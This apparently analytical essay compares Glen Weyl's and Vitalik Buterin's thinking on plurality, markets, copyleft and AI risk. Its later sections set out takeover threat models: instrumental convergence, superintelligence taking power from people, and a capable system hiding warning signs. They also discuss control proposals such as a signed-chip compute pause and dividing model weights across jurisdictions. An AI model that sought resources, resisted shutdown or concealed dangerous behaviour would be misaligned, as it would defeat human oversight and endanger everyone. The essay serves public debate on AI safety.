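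Many people would find it strange for two voters to beat three, which illustrates Weyl's worry about public acceptance. Buterin admitted that the method also has technical flaws. In the version for funding, the amount a cheat can extract still grows with the square of the number of accounts, when ideally it would grow only in proportion to that number.

### What Buterin doubted

Buterin thought that the ideas in *Plurality* were sometimes connected only by a general mood. For example, someone could believe that voting rules should account for social ties and also that great works usually come from a single author. He also noticed that the book has no real concept of better and worse ideas, only of combining more diverse ones, which he thought was a real tension for people who value expertise.

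Buterin suggested borrowing from prediction markets, where people bet on future events and those who are often wrong lose money. These markets are open to everyone, but they are not plural in Weyl's sense, because $1 million from one person counts the same as $1 million from a million people. Buterin proposed giving each person a subsidy to bet with, which would make the markets more plural while still rewarding people for being right.

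Buterin also wanted far more from technology in the long run than the book proposed. Weyl and Tang hoped that plurality could raise economic output by 10% and extend human life by two decades, goals he called ambitious for the next ten years.

Buterin concluded that plurality is best understood as a complement to people's existing frameworks for thinking about the world, not a substitute, because its principles can support opposite conclusions. Plurality favours adding independent forces to a system in which the powerful are all alike. That could be an argument for billionaires in a world of similar nation states, or for more active states in a world dominated by similar billionaires. Readers will probably choose according to what they already think of billionaires and states. Weyl had raised a similar doubt in 2022, when he asked himself whether pluralists "really stand for anything", but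 he hoped for more than Buterin did. He wanted plurality to become a coherent direction for technology, to rival AI and Web3 (the movement to rebuild the internet around blockchains). Buterin recommended trying its ideas first in social media, blockchain communities and local government.

### Less economics, more deliberate effort

Seven months before the review, Buterin explained in *The end of my childhood* (2024) why economics played a smaller part in his thinking than it had ten years earlier. He had spent much of his first five years in cryptocurrency looking for a governance system he could prove was the best possible, and eventually found results showing that none exists. He had also learned that whether flawed systems succeed depends mostly on things he had left out of his models, such as culture and how closely subgroups coordinate. He still used mathematics, but more often to make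 a rough first guess or to limit the damage in the worst case.

Buterin did not credit Weyl with any of this, and in the review he treated the changes in their views as parallel. Weyl had also kept more of his faith in formal design than Buterin had. In 2022, Weyl was "cautiously optimistic" that rules close to optimal in one mathematical model would also work well in several others. The two men differ in emphasis here, since neither now expects one perfect formula.

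Buterin's best evidence that markets need help comes from Ethereum. Prysm is one of several programs that people can run to help maintain the blockchain. If most of the network relies on one program, a single bug in it can endanger everything. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin reported that Prysm's share had fallen from above 70% to under 45%. He attributed this to deliberate effort and denied that it was an automatic market process. He made a related point in *The end of my childhood*, where he wrote that social campaigns had persuaded people to leave the dominant mining pool in Bitcoin and the dominant staking pool in Ethereum. (These pools combine many people's computing power or coins to earn rewards.)

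The figures show that people can correct a dangerous concentration without being ordered to. We can't tell from them how much public spirit contributed, because the people who run the software have money at stake and may simply have wanted to protect it. Ethereum's operators are also an unusually close community with shared values, so a similar appeal to drug companies might have much less effect.

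Weyl and Buterin criticized markets for different faults. Weyl worried that ownership of something with increasing returns turns into monopoly, while Buterin worried that the pursuit of profit leads people to build the wrong things, which could happen even in a market with no monopolies.

### Copyleft and increasing returns

Buterin later said he had come to share Weyl's concern. In July 2025 he published *Why I used to prefer permissive licenses and now favor copyleft*, about the terms on which programmers share their code. A permissive licence lets people do almost anything with the code, while a copyleft licence requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms.

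Two of Buterin's reasons for coming to favor copyleft were practical. Large companies had become used to open-source software, so they were less likely to refuse copyleft's stricter terms. The cryptocurrency industry had also become more "competitive and mercenary", as quoted in CryptoSlate's *Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin advocates copyleft to counter tech monopolies*, and he no longer expected people to share their code out of goodwill.

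The remaining reason was Weyl's economics. Buterin wrote that arguments in Weyl's style had convinced him that strict property rights are not the best policy when returns increase with scale. Suppose one company has twice the resources of another and makes more than twice the progress. A year later it might have 2.02 times the resources. If the ratio kept growing by 1% a year, it would take about 70 years to double, but a bigger lead grows faster, so one company eventually controls everything.

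In the past, ideas spread quickly enough to prevent this. Workers took their skills to new employers, and rivals took products apart to see how they worked. Buterin feared that these channels were no longer enough, partly because companies can now sell products that customers can use but not modify. Copyleft helps knowledge spread again without a government deciding whom to favour. But a company rich enough to write all its own code can ignore it.

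Here Buterin explicitly credits Weyl with changing his mind about property, which matters to d/acc because the programme depends so heavily on open-source development. However, the essay came 20 months after *My techno-optimism*, so it is evidence of how Buterin's thinking developed rather than of where d/acc came from. Buterin also seems to have chosen copyleft as the remedy himself.

In December 2025, Buterin extended the argument in *Balance of power*, which combines the two criticisms of markets. He argued that companies seeking profit tend to move in the same direction, and that larger ones have more to gain from reshaping the world around them, for example by lobbying. His remedies were all meant to spread technology and control over it more widely. He approved of the American ban on agreements that stop workers from joining a competitor, and suggested taxing products according to how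 proprietary they are. He also wanted to revive a self-assessed tax on intellectual property. In 2018 he had worried that self-assessed taxes could cost people their homes, but that concern doesn't apply to patents.

Other remedies don't need government action. People could build alternative apps for a social network without its owner's permission, so that users keep their contacts but choose what to see. Buterin then recommended returning to Weyl and Tang's idea of plurality as another way to spread power. Weyl and Buterin therefore now agree about the effects of increasing returns but emphasize different remedies. Weyl is more interested in shared ownership, and Buterin in tools that work without anyone's consent.

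According to ForkLog, Buterin argued that every serious project needs a model for staying decentralized as well as a business model. He did not object to size alone. Lido, a service that pools people's Ethereum deposits, controlled 24% of the currency deposited to secure the network, but he thought it was not a threat because many independent operators ran it and its governance was distributed. This is close to Weyl's view that independence matters more than numbers.

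### Democracy without binding votes

In a post on 8 March 2026, Buterin returned to what he called "democratic things", with less hope than before for mechanisms with binding results and more for tools that help people find consensus. He was already moving in this direction in his review of *Plurality*, where he estimated that the success of governance depends about 20% on the formal rules and 80% on how people talk before they vote.

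Weyl has been working on conversation too. Microsoft describes a proposal by him and his co-authors for "prosocial" social media, in which labels would show the communities where a post is socially accepted and users could look up opposing views on divisive subjects. The proposal wouldn't require anyone to vote. Weyl and Buterin are close here, even though their best-known joint interests, quadratic voting and quadratic funding, are formal rules for making decisions.

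The March post also treated equality as a minimum for everyone and pluralism as room for rival elites. Weyl and Buterin seem to differ on principle here, because Weyl's groups have to be accountable to their members, while a rival elite can be useful in Buterin's sense without being internally democratic, as long as it keeps other powers in check. In *Balance of power*, Buterin had supported philanthropy by billionaires on these grounds, since they can pay for things that both markets and governments neglect. He had also objected when technology executives joined forces with the American government instead of counterbalancing it.

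They also seem to disagree about whether groups matter in themselves. Buterin accepts that good rules must take account of people's connections, but he calls himself a defender of freedom, and he praised Message Checker for the choice it gave each user. In *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (May 2026), a conversation with Sophia Dew and Binji Pande, he discussed "sanctuary technology", which means systems that offer safety and coordination without taking away individual freedom.

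Their approaches to existing institutions are easier to reconcile. Tang's favourite example from Taiwan is a group of volunteers who built improved copies of government websites, which people could reach by changing an "o" in the address to a zero. Ministries later adopted many of the improvements. Buterin has put more effort into alternatives that stay separate. In 2024 he wanted Ethereum's community to build a full set of digital tools as independent of Silicon Valley as China's are. But he admired the Taiwanese method for keeping some freedom to leave while bringing the benefits back to everyone. He also thought new online communities would need plurality to cooperate with one another and with the places where their members live.

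## How do their views of AI risk differ?

Weyl thinks that intelligence, like society, arises between people. In 2020 he and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that AI is an ideology, not a technology. He wrote about AI again in 2021 with six co-authors, including Danielle Allen and the economist Daron Acemoglu.

### Weyl's case against autonomous machines

*How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) accepts that many of the algorithms behind modern AI are useful, but objects to the leading labs' goal of building machines that work independently of people and surpass them. OpenAI, for example, said it wanted "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

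They argued that this goal concentrates power almost by design, because engineers who want to show that a machine is intelligent by itself have reason to put as many resources into it and involve as few people as possible. Microsoft, which employed Weyl and some of the other authors, had invested $1 billion through OpenAI in developing the language model GPT-3, with a staff of about 150. That is nearly $7 million per employee, roughly the ratio of Soviet investment in 1975 to the staff of Gosplan, the state planning agency. The comparison shows how few people directed the money, but Gosplan planned a whole economy and OpenAI had competitors.

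Much of their evidence was economic. Between 1947 and 1987, new technology in the United States created work about as fast as it took it away. Since then, machines have taken over tasks faster than new tasks have appeared, and Acemoglu and a colleague estimated that automation accounts for 50 to 70% of the rise in wage inequality. The authors acknowledged that this automation did not rely on the tools people now call AI. The figures therefore show the effects that replacing workers can have, but not that AI must have the same effects.

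The authors also thought human-level ability was a particularly bad target. In their view, a machine far below or far above human level at a task is not much of a substitute for workers, while one close to human level competes with them directly and adds little. They preferred projects such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Computers were already better than people at this, and the predictions help medical researchers in their work. The argument makes sense for specialized tools, but a machine far above human level at almost everything could replace the researchers too.

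Siddarth and colleagues thought the long-term dangers of AI were real. They worried about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a system to pursue whatever it measures at the expense of what people want. Social media companies had already shown the problem by maximizing engagement, which helped to spread outrage. A more powerful and independent system could do more damage. They thought the AI field was contradicting itself by trying to build such systems while calling them the greatest source of future risk. They wanted limited systems that stay closely connected to human institutions.

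The authors based this on their view that intelligence belongs mainly to groups and cultures. They cited research showing that early modern humans improved their stone tools very slowly when they had no institutions for communicating and remembering what they learned. Many of the authors thought "artificial general intelligence" was too poorly defined even to oppose.

This is a weak reason to doubt that AI could be dangerous, because the group need not include people. Many AI agents could divide up work and share what they learn. The paper also called the vision of autonomous intelligence implausible, which is harder to maintain now that AI has helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The concern about who controls AI does not depend on these doubts about what it can do.

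They thought that hopes and fears about AI both led to central planning, because optimists wanted to give a small group vast resources to benefit everyone, while people worried about extinction wanted a small group to keep the technology under tight control. They also thought a race between the West and China would push both sides towards central planning, whoever won.

They therefore thought most AI safety research was valuable but inadequate. They compared efforts to soften the field's effects to diversifying the aristocracy of pre-revolutionary France. They also warned that researchers who accept the goal of autonomous AI can end up with "a defensive stance", trying to contain forces that somebody unscrupulous may release anyway. The warning came two years before d/acc but applies to it fairly well. Buterin's later attention to helping people thrive, as well as survive, is a partial answer.

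As an alternative, Siddarth and colleagues proposed "digital plurality", a variety of technologies that complement people and let them help set goals. Their examples included Wikipedia and Taiwan's digital democracy projects. The seven authors said they disagreed about many things, so Weyl may not hold every view in the paper. The paper also predates ChatGPT and is a better guide to why he distrusts the AI industry than to how likely he now thinks superintelligence is.

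### Buterin's fear of superintelligence

Buterin emphasized extinction much more. In his 2023 essay he described AI as a new type of mind that could overtake people and become the dominant species on Earth, rather than just another technology like the telephone or the printing press. Climate change, nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would probably leave some communities to rebuild. But he thought a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks, might leave no survivors if it turned against humanity.

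Buterin relied on an argument called instrumental convergence. Whatever an AI's goal is, the AI can usually achieve it more easily with more resources and less interference. People occupy a planet full of resources and might try to switch the AI off. Nobody knows how to give an AI the goal of protecting people in a way that holds up reliably in unexpected situations. Buterin called the argument speculative but noted that it had survived more than a decade of scrutiny.

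Buterin was also uneasy about futures in which everyone survives. When he asked for fictional worlds with superintelligent AI that people would want to live in, the most common answer was Iain Banks's *Culture* novels. Their human characters live long and comfortable lives, but machines make nearly all the important decisions, and he thought the humans were effectively pets. He doubted that people could keep giving orders to superintelligent AI. An adult who was legally the slave of an eight-year-old could probably persuade the child to sign a release, and a superintelligence would have a similar advantage over its owners.

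Buterin's other fear, that AI could strengthen dictators, was closer to Weyl's. Dictators have always needed many people to carry out orders, and some of those people refuse. An army of robots would remove that restraint, and AI surveillance could let a few hundred people watch a whole country.

Buterin polled his followers about such concentration in nine small polls, covering three possible monopolists on each of three platforms. In all nine, most respondents preferred delaying advanced AI by ten years to letting one group monopolize it. The respondents were not a representative sample of the public, but the results surprised Buterin and suggest that his audience disliked monopoly more than it wanted rapid progress.

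Buterin thought spreading AI among many owners would not be enough, because he doubted that competing AIs would stay in balance. He said in 2025 that decentralized AI might prevent one human faction from ruling everyone, but that it does not adequately address the risk that AIs take power from people as a whole. His preferred solution is for people to become part of the superintelligence. Developers would start by building AI as a tool instead of an independent agent. Brain-computer interfaces and similar devices would then connect people to it more closely, until the most capable minds combined human and machine.

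### Liability and a pause

The criticism of d/acc that Buterin found most compelling came from AI safety researchers. They said defensive technology might be enough if strong AI were 50 years away, but not if it arrived in three years and superintelligence followed three years later. They thought governments would also have to slow down the dangerous work. Buterin agreed that his first essay had offered little beyond vague appeals on how to do this, and in 2025 he suggested two measures.

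Buterin's first choice was legal liability for harm caused by AI. If users are liable, they have reason to choose systems that do only what they ask, which he described as "mecha suits for the human mind". Many users couldn't pay for a catastrophe, so he also considered liability for developers and for companies that offer AI as a service. More unusually, he suggested making the owners of equipment liable if an AI hacked it and used it to cause catastrophic harm. A laboratory or data centre would then have a strong financial reason to improve its security. This is in the spirit of d/acc, but it would also punish some victims of an attack, including operators who couldn't afford good protection.

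Buterin liked liability because it doesn't depend on guessing what future AI will look like. California's proposed SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. He had disagreed with critics who called the bill a threat to open-source software, but he came to think it was too closely tied to the technology of the time. The Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a leading model for only about $6 million. But liability does little to restrain armed forces, which Buterin considered the most likely source of a disaster with superintelligence.

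If liability wasn't enough, Buterin wanted the world to be able to cut its available computing power by about 90 to 99% for one or two years. Governments could do this by registering industrial AI hardware and checking where it is. He also described a more automatic version, in which manufacturers would put a secure chip in each large AI machine. The machine would run only if the chip received a signature every week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The same signatures would work for every machine, so the bodies could not stop some countries' machines while keeping a favoured country's running.

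This reduces the danger of favouritism but still gives a few institutions a lot of power. Any one of them could stop most advanced AI by refusing to sign, which is hard to reconcile with Buterin's distrust of central authorities. He accepted that risk as a last resort and limited it by exempting consumer devices. The cut would also leave up to a tenth of the world's computing power running.

Another objection to relying on defense is that humanity may get only one try. Societies usually improve their defenses after something goes wrong. Hospitals discover their weaknesses during an epidemic, and programmers learn what to fix after a cyberattack. If the first superintelligence to escape control killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. Liability could help only by making people more careful beforehand.

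Of Buterin's proposals, the pause comes closest to meeting this objection, because he wanted the means to impose it ready in advance and expected people to use them when AI systems began to behave dangerously. He thought one year of work with wartime urgency could be worth a hundred years of complacency. But the signs of danger might be ambiguous, or a capable system might hide them, and chips made without the pause control would keep working. His answer is reasonable if a clear warning comes before the catastrophe, but much weaker otherwise.

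### The argument with Scott Alexander

By 2026, the debate over who should slow down had extended to what individuals at AI companies should do. The blogger Scott Alexander criticized the idea, known as "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA), that people who think their AI company is endangering the world should resign and publicly explain why. He wanted to leave room for Plan C, in which safety-minded labs stay in the race, build as large a lead as possible, and pause together when AI is about to become really dangerous. They would use the pause to make one system safe and release it just before less careful rivals caught up.

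In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Buterin disagreed with Scott Alexander, whom he had counted among his heroes since he was a teenager. He wrote that Alexander's ideas about morality had become "a cornerstone of my own philosophy". The most important was that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did. Alexander had applied this to public debate by distinguishing symmetric weapons, such as violence, from asymmetric ones, such as logical argument, which work better for people who are right. Buterin's preference for technologies that are better at protecting than destroying looks like the same idea applied to engineering.

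Buterin thought Plan C failed this test. He found it wiser and better intentioned than the open jingoism of some American technologists, but he thought the two were the same in practice, because in both cases people decide that they are the good guys and race to build something dangerous before the bad guys do. He thought AI circles around San Francisco had come to think in terms of small coalitions instead of large ones. He said he had only medium confidence in his argument.

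Some of his objections were practical. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he questioned whether developers can align a powerful system and whether the leading lab could keep control under the pressure of a race. If several labs adopted Plan C, each might see the others' progress as a threat. The pause could last only as long as the leaders' advantage, so they would have to keep racing until the last moment to have any time for safety.

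Alexander was less enthusiastic about racing than Plan C might suggest. Zvi Mowshowitz strongly disagreed with him in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), but noted that he still supported a global pause. In a reply to Buterin, which Ben Pace quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), Alexander said his first choice was a global pause and his second was a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He accepted that the companies might fail to agree, but he did not think the better side should then surrender. He compared this to war, which he hated, though he still wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army.

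Pace offered a different comparison, in which drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the Mexican government and a second militia plans to do so first, arrest the cartels and restore democracy. A government that stopped the cartels would still have reason to arrest the second militia. This comparison fits better than the Ukraine one if a careful lab could also lose control of its AI, because its work would then add to the danger it hoped to prevent. Alexander's case is stronger if other companies would build the same AI just as quickly without that lab.

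Buterin was also sympathetic to labs in China and elsewhere that release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. American critics accuse some of these labs of "distillation attacks", or training their models on the outputs of stronger ones. Buterin had trouble taking the insult seriously. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reported his view that open-weight models could reduce the closed labs' advantage and give more people access to defensive tools. He also doubted that the closed labs' plans for sharing their wealth would give people in other countries any enforceable claim to it. Weyl and his co-authors had made a related complaint in 2021, that companies doing little to share power at the time could not credibly promise future redistribution.

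Open-weight models are difficult to reconcile with Buterin's fear of extinction, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have copies of it. His proposed cut in computing power would avoid part of this problem by restricting hardware rather than models, but it would be less effective against a model small enough to run on the machines he wanted to exempt.

Buterin's alternative to Plan C was to distribute defensive AI widely, with cryptographic checks and oversight across borders. He also considered what he would do if he were more worried about superintelligence and open-weight models but kept Alexander's ethics. One proposal, which EconoTimes described as a "transparent sandbox", would physically divide a model's parameters between several jurisdictions so that no organization could easily obtain the whole set. Like the weekly signatures, it would make dangerous AI depend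 on cooperation between institutions that may not trust each other. He suggested that people already working in the labs could also move to projects of clear social benefit or leave quietly.

### Where Weyl and Buterin part ways

Buterin's criticism of Plan C closely resembles what Weyl and his co-authors wrote in 2021. They all warned against trusting a small group to control AI for everyone's benefit, even when the group's stated purpose was safety. The resemblance is not evidence of influence, and Buterin credited Alexander with the moral basis of his argument.

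Weyl and Buterin both want AI that extends what people can do, but they differ on machine intelligence that works independently of people. "How AI Fails Us" (Siddarth et al.), which Weyl co-wrote, argues that such intelligence is a confused goal and that pursuing it wastes money and weakens democracy. Buterin thinks it may well be achievable, which is why he wants people to keep control over it. The two views support many of the same projects today, but they would have different consequences if a lab were about to build a superintelligence.

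Buterin would then want the power to stop most of the world's AI hardware. Weyl and his co-authors wanted researchers and funders to change direction long before that point, and their reasons would apply even if superintelligence were impossible. They would probably have been uncomfortable giving three international bodies the power to stop the hardware, since they distrusted safety plans that depend on central control. However, changing the direction of research is slow and offers little protection against a lab that refuses to change.

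Weyl and Buterin are closer on brain-computer interfaces than Buterin's talk of merging with machines might suggest. Siddarth and colleagues included these devices among the approaches that move away from competition between people and machines, though they did not consider them a complete break with the industry's goals. In 2025, Buterin referred to Plurality when discussing how the devices could communicate thoughts in more detail. He also sees them as a way to keep people involved in decisions that machines would otherwise make alone. That would help humanity only if most people could get the devices and trust them, because a merger open only to a few would give them an enormous advantage over everyone else.
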